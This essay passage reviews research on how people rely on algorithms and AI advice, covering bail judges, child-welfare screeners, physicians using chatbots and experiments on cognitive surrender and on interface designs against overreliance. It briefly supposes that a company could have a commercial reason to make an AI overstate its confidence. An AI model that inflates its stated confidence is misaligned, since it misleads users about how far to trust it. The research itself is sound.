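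The trial mainly aimed to show that interval cancers would not be appreciably more common with AI, and it succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction. But the rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is statistically stronger (p = 0.031), but sensitivity can rise without a large drop in missed cancers. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including slow-growing ones that would not have appeared before the next round. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity in the AI group would have been about 78%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused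 harm, but ecancer reports that screening with AI found more clinically relevant cancers and that fewer women in that group were later diagnosed with an aggressive or advanced cancer.

MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists without it, while Agarwal and colleagues compared the same kind of reader with and without AI. MASAI's success therefore does not contradict their finding that predictions failed to help on average. The trial also cannot show whether the extra detections came from focusing radiologists' attention on high-risk mammograms or from showing them the AI's marks, because the AI group had both. Most of the saved work came from low-risk mammograms, where a wrong score could remove the second reading but not the first.

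## Judges, doctors and call screeners who overrule an algorithm

The radiologists who gave a good AI too little weight were repeating a pattern that psychologists have documented since the 1950s. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the judgements of experts who studied each case with simple formulas that combined a few recorded facts. Both were used to predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a training course or a prisoner would break parole. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

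Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6% to 16%. The two were often about equal, so an expert who ignores a formula does not always lose accuracy, but she seldom gains any, and using the formula takes less of her time.

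### The broken leg

Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. People should overrule the formula in this case, because broken legs are too rare for it to include, but anyone can see how one would affect his plans.

The broken leg justifies an override because it strongly affects whether the professor goes to the cinema. A 90% chance of going is odds of 9 to 1. If a newly broken leg is 1,000 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go, the professor's chance of going falls below 1%. A head cold that is twice as common among people who stay at home lowers the odds only to 4.5 to 1, or 82%, so the prediction should stay the same. A fact reverses the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay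 at home as among people who go.

In practice, experts too often see a case as an exception to the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that experts who are free to overrule a formula spoil more correct predictions than they fix wrong ones. One reason is that every case contains many details the formula ignores. If an expert notices 20 such details per case, and each has a 2% chance of striking her as exceptional, about a third of cases will seem to contain an exception. Experts also get little feedback on their decisions. For example, a judge who jails a defendant never finds out whether he would have come back to court.

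A few false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases contain a broken leg, which makes the formula wrong, and that the formula is right in 90% of the other 990. An expert who never overrides it will be right 89.1% of the time. If she overrides it only in the ten real exceptions, she will be right 90.1% of the time. But if she also overrides it in 90 cases that merely look exceptional, she will spoil 81 correct predictions and fix nine wrong ones, and her accuracy will fall to 82.9%. If she makes more than about 12 false exceptions for every ten real ones, she will be less accurate than if she had never overridden the formula.

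### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the effects of bail judges overruling an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges decided whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested again. The algorithm scored each of these two risks from 1 to 6, based mainly on the defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended jail for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests.

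The study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Some overrides could reflect how lenient or strict a judge is, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 whom the algorithm rated safest had been released instead.

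Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so they all saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers used the results of these lenient judges to estimate how often all defendants below that score would have committed misconduct if released.

At the release rates the judges chose, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random. The misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% among the defendants the judges did release. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have committed misconduct.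 That 9% is uncertain, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer, since it held when the researchers extrapolated less, when they counted only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though with a standard error of six points, the true share could be close to zero or twice as large. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

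The better judges seem to have differed from the others mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode the algorithm no less often and had no more experience, though former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Court records showed that the worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from the staff who had assessed the defendant. They also overreacted to other people's cases. After seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

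Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Their "better" group included every judge with less than a 90% estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so some of its members probably did worse too. Judges also had few chances to discover facts the algorithm lacked that justified an override. They usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes and in which they seldom asked the defendant anything. Judges who questioned defendants might find more such facts, or they might only find more misleading ones, such as an out-of-state address.

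### Call screeners with faulty scores

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better information for overruling their algorithm. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by turning hundreds of items from public records into a score from 1 to 20. When the tool predicts a high risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

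For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros where a family had a record, so the tool sometimes treated a long history with public services as no history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool.

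| Score the screener saw | Share of cases sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Mandatory screen-in, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory screen-in, but the recalculated score was below the threshold | 57% |
| 11 to 15, and correct or too high | about 30% |
| 11 to 15, but too low | almost 60% |

The screeners noticed danger that the tool had missed. Among cases that should have been mandatory screen-ins, they investigated about the same share whether the displayed score was high or far too low. When they investigated a family whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, social workers opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other families in that range. The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale.

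The tool did influence the call screeners. They investigated 71% of the cases it labelled mandatory, up from 58% of the cases it would have labelled mandatory before its introduction. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the screeners could still correct its mistakes. They had access to the original records and the call itself, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation. If the second is right, screeners who have always had a score may be worse at noticing a wrong one, as Bainbridge feared for operators who had never run a plant by hand.

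This result is compatible with the judges' poor performance because the two studies used different standards. The bail study compared judges with an algorithm that was working as intended. The Allegheny study showed that the screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the corrupted ones, but not that the screeners would have beaten the correct scores. Some of the recalculated scores may also have used facts that emerged after the call, such as a change in who was suspected of the abuse, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think these mattered less than the zeros. The fault did create something close to Meehl's exception, because the screeners knew an important fact about the family that was missing from the formula.

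### Physicians with chatbots

Doctors who use a chatbot can ask it to explain its answers, which the judges and screeners could not do with their scores. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

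The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Its estimated lead over the physicians without it was 16 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 30. The researchers had also refined the prompt beforehand and given the model the whole case, while the physicians had to decide what to ask. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

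The trial took place in late 2023, and later studies have been more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians made treatment decisions rather than diagnoses. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *From Tool to Teammate* responded to the 2024 result by testing a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on a diagnosis, and physicians who used it also improved.

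Two studies recorded what doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors complex kidney cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical sources.

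| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, two ways of working | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87% |

The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. The last figure for CORA comes from the study's counts of right and wrong answers. In every row, the doctors with AI did worse than the AI would have done alone.

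Most of that gap came from correct advice that doctors did not take. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the doctor's first answer was wrong, and the doctor adopted the right answer in 85 of them. Of the doctors' 69 first answers that were right, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. That count may understate how easily wrong advice misled the doctors, if the 69 include cases where GPT-5 agreed with them.

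In the skin study, physicians rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at almost equal rates. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong (RAIR) and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of the cases where the advice was wrong (RSR). But CORA was right much more often than it was wrong, so physicians had far more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They failed to use correct advice 61 times and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 17 times.

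The physicians relied mostly on the citations. When they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted correct advice 76.9% of the time, compared with 34.0% when they saw no support. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 34.8% of the time if they saw support and 92.0% if they did not, though this comparison covers only 48 decisions. The citations were not assigned at random, so a persuasive answer may have made its sources look more supportive. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look alone might explain part of the improvement.

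The cases in these experiments were already summarised, which favours the AI. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic. The best evidence from ordinary practice comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without one. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

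### Quiz players who took the advice

Experts do not always resist correct advice this much. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave its final answer.

The teams missed correct help more often than wrong advice misled them, but both errors were rare. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% (about 39) of the 998 cases where their own answer was wrong and the AI could have helped. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% (about 11) of the 666 cases where their own was right. The two groups add up to more than the study's 1,440 decisions, so the rates are best read as approximate.

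Confidence explains most of the missed chances to correct a wrong answer. Teams kept a wrong answer 16.9% of the time when they were confident in it and 1.1% of the time when they were unsure. In the 31 cases where one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Players often had no firm answer of their own, which probably accounts for much of the difference between them and the doctors.

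The teams also achieved complementarity: their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 77.6% for someone who always picked the better of the two AIs. The question writers had made this easier by choosing questions that suited people and AI systems differently. The players also got quick feedback, whereas a bail judge may wait months to learn how a released defendant behaved. Over the tournament, the players became better at telling which AI was right.

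### Aversion and appreciation

The bail judges might have overruled a human adviser just as often, so their overrides don't necessarily show a dislike of algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested for such a dislike by asking people to forecast how well business students would do. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the person. They seemed to lose confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same or worse mistakes.

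Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They moved their estimates further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

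The two findings are compatible because the participants who lost faith in the model had seen it fail, while those who preferred the algorithm's advice had not. Preferring an algorithm's advice to a stranger's is also different from preferring it to one's own judgment. Both papers' results suggest that an expert would resist an algorithm's verdict on her own case if she had seen it err before.

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin and colleagues (2025), traced the difference to what people believe about the task. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and that the decision does not need to account for individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a person. This fits the broken-leg problem closely, since an expert who believes that every defendant or patient is a special case will see an exception in each one.

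De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best model will often be wrong. Forecasters therefore have more chances to see an algorithm fail. In later experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Small adjustments also limit the damage from false exceptions, but they would not be enough for a real broken leg.

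### Should a better source replace one's own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person should still weigh her own reasons once she has the verdict of a more reliable source. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the verdict should replace them, a view known as preemption. If someone is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working the question out herself, adding her own reasons only gives her chances to depart from the verdict. Jennifer Lackey replies that it is better to treat an expert as an adviser, whose word is weighed with the other evidence. She argues that a person who has set aside all her own reasons cannot recognise when an authority has said something absurd or monstrous. Both philosophers were writing about human authorities, so applying their views to a formula extends them.

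Lackey's view handles the professor's case easily, because the formula's 90% is strong evidence that he will go to the cinema and the broken leg is much stronger evidence that he won't. Preemption seems to imply that an observer should still expect him to go. A defender of preemption can answer that the formula is not an authority on professors with broken legs, because its record comes from people who could walk. That answer seems right, but it requires the observer to use the broken leg as evidence about the formula, when she was supposed to set it aside as evidence about the professor. A judge could take an out-of-state address into account in the same way, by saying that the algorithm was not designed for defendants like this one.

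In principle, weighing the reasons is better than preemption, or always following the formula. In the example of 1,000 predictions, a person who weighed every reason correctly would be right 90.1% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the formula. But few people weigh reasons that well. Preemption would raise the accuracy of an expert who sees 90 false exceptions along with ten real ones from 82.9% to 89.1%, and most of the bail judges would have gained from it too. In Allegheny County, however, the same policy would have left some children without an investigation because a database had returned zeros.

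A defender of preemption therefore has to specify, before a case arises, which facts justify overriding the formula. A reasonable test is whether the formula lacks the fact or has it wrong, and whether the fact is strong enough to make the opposite outcome more likely. A family history that the tool had recorded as zero could pass this test, but an out-of-state address would fail because it did little to predict whether a defendant would commit misconduct.

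## Chatbot users, and the designs meant to make them check

Chatbot users decide whether to consult the chatbot, and they get answers in fluent prose, usually with reasons. Most know less about their question than the doctors and judges knew about theirs, so accepting the answer is often sensible. Recent experiments have measured how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, and whether design changes help them spot those answers or only make them more reluctant to accept any answer.

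### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

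In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult the chatbot and 121 could not. The first group consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was correct and 79.8% if it was wrong.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting a machine's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of the work but keeps reasoning, as with a calculator. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents AI as just as influential as the other two in today's decisions, but the experiments did not measure how often people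 consult AI in daily life.

Participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong took its answer 79.8% of the time, but this overstates the harm, because many would have given the same tempting answer anyway. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points overall, and participants consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected accuracy only when consulted, accuracy on the puzzles where they consulted it fell by about 27 points. That means 100 consultations with a wrong chatbot led to about 27 fewer correct answers. By the same calculation, 100 consultations with a correct chatbot led to about 46 more.

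Participants with access to the chatbot did slightly better on average, solving about 51% of the puzzles compared with 46% for those without it. The chatbot was right about half the time. If participants behaved the same way with a less accurate chatbot, they would still benefit as long as it was right on more than about 36% of puzzles.

The evidence that people accepted answers without scrutiny is also indirect. Across the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of consultations in which the chatbot was wrong as surrender, because the participant gave its answer. They classified another 19.7% as offloading, because the participant rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle. Someone who worked through the puzzle, fell for the tempting answer and then saw the chatbot agree would also count as surrendering.

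### Giving up "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

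In one experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the experiments' unpaid conditions, access to AI reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so participants must have abandoned some correct answers they would have given on their own. The drop in declined questions was similar in another experiment, where the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it. Unpaid participants declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

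One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 and answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. Those with AI reported an average of 75.9 but answered 10% correctly.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In a later experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer, with a reminder before every question. Among people with AI, payment reduced the number of questions on which they asked for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 11% to 16% and the share they declined to answer from 2% to 8%. Paid participants without AI declined to answer 41%. These averages imply that paid participants with AI lost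 about 36 cents over the six questions, and those without it about 3 cents.

### Was it unreasonable to defer?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But Guo and colleagues' objection to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right applies here too. A reader can't tell from a question about a film turtle that a language model will get it wrong. When the researchers tried several newer models, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

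Without payment, participants lost no more by answering wrongly than by saying "I don't know", so anyone who had an answer might as well give it. With payment, answering was worthwhile if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who believed that chatbots are right three times out of four should have answered every question. The fall from 44% to 3% shows that people treat an AI's answer as a good enough reason to respond, but it does not show that they are wrong to do so. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

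Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a better source can be the best policy. That defence is weaker for their puzzles than for the film questions, because participants can check a puzzle answer themselves but would have to find the film to check the colour of the turtle. If the chatbot's answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is that the ball costs 10 cents, a participant can work out in seconds that the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle.

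Neither set of experiments can be used to estimate everyday harm, because the researchers chose how often the AI failed. If a chatbot were wrong on 5% of puzzles instead of half, and people used it in the same way, they would gain about 44 correct answers and lose one or two for every 100 consultations. The gain would be smaller on questions that people can already answer, but behaviour that looks reckless in the experiment would usually help them get more answers right.

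The participants' confidence is harder to justify on these grounds. People who defer to a source should be about as confident in its answer as its record warrants. In the first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong half the time. Participants who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

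Much of this overconfidence was present without the chatbot. In the third experiment, participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 25 points without the chatbot and about 26 points with it. The chatbot's mistakes are dangerous because users do not become less confident when it is wrong, and a drop in confidence might prompt them to check. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since a participant's odds of being right rose by 22% with each additional ten points of confidence.

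Chatbots can also make people more confident in themselves. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat. In one experiment, 300 participants were randomly assigned to receive an AI's advice or no advice. Those who received it became more confident both in the AI and in their own planning. An AI's good record can justify trusting the AI, but it doesn't justify users' greater confidence in their own planning.

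The researchers removed a key step from the AI's plans to test whether people would notice the gap. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but did not check the output thoroughly and missed key information. These were omission errors, like those of Skitka's students, who missed gauge readings when the monitoring aid gave no prompt. A long, detailed plan may make a missing step harder to notice.

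### Payment and feedback

A remedy for overreliance should be judged by how it affects users' responses to both right and wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a warning makes users reject an extra tenth of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. Users will reject eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. Overreliance will fall, but most users will do worse. A useful measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones is the share of right answers they follow minus the share of wrong answers they follow.

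In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | Followed when the chatbot was right | Followed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

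The share of wrong answers that participants rejected rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and they also followed more of the right answers. They clearly got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had only learned that the chatbot was unreliable, they would have followed fewer right answers too.

Participants with payment and feedback improved partly because they worked harder on the puzzles. On a puzzle without the chatbot, they were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. When they had access to a chatbot that was wrong, they solved only 45.5%. Over all the puzzles with a chatbot, they solved 63.3%, so a chatbot that was wrong half the time gave them no benefit on average, though it helped the others slightly.

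The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which mattered more. Payment alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments, but film details are also harder to work out than puzzles. Employers can reward accuracy, but they usually cannot tell people immediately whether each answer was right. Time pressure is more common at work, but in the second puzzle experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy and did not reliably change how well people told right advice from wrong.

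### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Designers have often hoped that users would spot mistakes if a machine explained its answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

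| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When answers came with no explanation or sources, people agreed more with the wrong ones than with the right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer alone, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

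Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was somewhat larger for right answers, but the experiment does not show that explanations helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations may persuade people because reasons make an answer look more competent, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell good reasons from bad ones. The researchers produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, and it gave fluent reasons.

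When answers came with sources, participants agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened at least one, they agreed with 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones. When they had links but opened none, the figures were 75% and 76%.

Participants chose whether to open a link, so those who did may simply have been more careful. People who opened a link spent about a minute longer on the question but still accepted most wrong answers, even though the sources were generally accurate. The doctors in the skin study also tended to accept wrong advice when they thought the citations supported it.

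Which design gives the highest overall accuracy depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment, the chatbot was right half the time, and people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would answer 69% correctly with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. A company that measured only overall accuracy would then prefer explanations to sources, even though explanations make users more likely to accept the chatbot's remaining errors.

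Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

The contradictions arose by chance in the explanations for only three questions, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between questions. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction. The study therefore shows that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained contradictions, but it cannot show that contradictions help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because a careless slip might also lead them to reject a right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest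 that chatbots should highlight inconsistencies, and they recommend testing such designs before release.

### Asking the chatbot again

Users who doubt an answer can question the chatbot further. Kim and colleagues observed this in a smaller study of 16 people, who each answered three questions with ChatGPT. Participants agreed with 33 of its 34 right first answers and nine of its 13 wrong ones. They then answered the questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

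The study was too small to show that follow-up questions never help, but *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* describes a similar pattern. Researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used the answers in a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who accepted more errors tended to skip reading the task, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot. Some hesitated over an error and asked about it, then accepted it. People who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they had pasted.

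These are correlations, so making people edit pasted text might not make them notice more errors. But asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer is a poor check in principle. The second answer comes from the same model and often rests on the same mistaken assumption, so a user who becomes more confident when the two agree is counting the same evidence twice.

### Confidence scores

A chatbot could instead show which of its answers are doubtful. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that gave a confidence score with each recommendation. Accuracy rose by 20% with well-calibrated scores. With miscalibrated scores it rose by only 2%, which could be due to chance. People accepted wrong recommendations when the confidence score was high and rejected right ones when miscalibrated scores were low.

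An example shows why calibration matters. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions and a user would be right on 75% of any group of them. The AI marks half of its answers as 95% confident and half as 65%, and both figures are accurate. If the user follows the AI on the first half and her own judgement on the second, she will get 85 right. If the AI assigns the same labels at random, the answers marked 95% will be right only 80% of the time. The same strategy will then give her 77 or 78 correct answers, fewer than the 80 she would get by accepting every answer.

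Well-calibrated confidence scores therefore seem to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but only as far as the scores themselves separate the two. Users are relying on the machine's estimate of its own reliability, and a poor estimate can mislead them. Participants in the experiment also found the AI more useful when it expressed high confidence, which could give a company a commercial reason to overstate that confidence.

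### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is meant to make users think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forms of it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Participants had to click to see the AI's suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait for it to appear. These designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

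A fall in overreliance does not necessarily mean that users have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, because they may also have become more reluctant to accept right ones. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance* warns that cognitive forcing can cause underreliance and adds to users' mental effort. In the film experiments, unpaid participants who had to click to request the AI's advice did so on about five of the six questions, which suggests that requiring a click does little to deter people from seeking advice.

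Bo, Wan and Anderson tested other interventions for overreliance and underreliance in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025). 400 people answered law-school admission questions or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. One intervention added a disclaimer that the model could be wrong. Another highlighted the words the model was uncertain about, and a third gave the model's reasoning but left users to work out the answer.

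The interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed less advice but mostly got no better at choosing which advice to follow. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice. A general disclaimer is unlikely to help people choose, since it looks the same next to right and wrong answers. Highlighting uncertain words could in principle help, but a model can assign a low probability to the wording of a correct fact and a high probability to a common mistake.

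In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), Srinivasan and Thomason varied the AI's explanations according to how much the user trusted it at that moment. The AI explained why its advice might be right when trust was low, and why it might be wrong when trust was high. In tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, this reduced inappropriate reliance, which includes both overreliance and underreliance, by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%.

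These are the best results from the experiments rather than typical ones, but they are more encouraging than a fall in overreliance alone. Users may not have become better at judging individual answers. Trust can drift up or down for reasons unrelated to the next question, and correcting the drift will prevent some overreliance and some underreliance. The method also requires a current measure of trust, which a workplace tool would have to get by repeatedly asking users or by guessing from their behaviour.

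### Trust carried from one task to the next

The remedies above mostly concern one kind of task, but people use the same chatbot for many. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks but stayed constant within each. Participants estimated how accurate it was and decided, case by case, whether to accept its output or act on their own.

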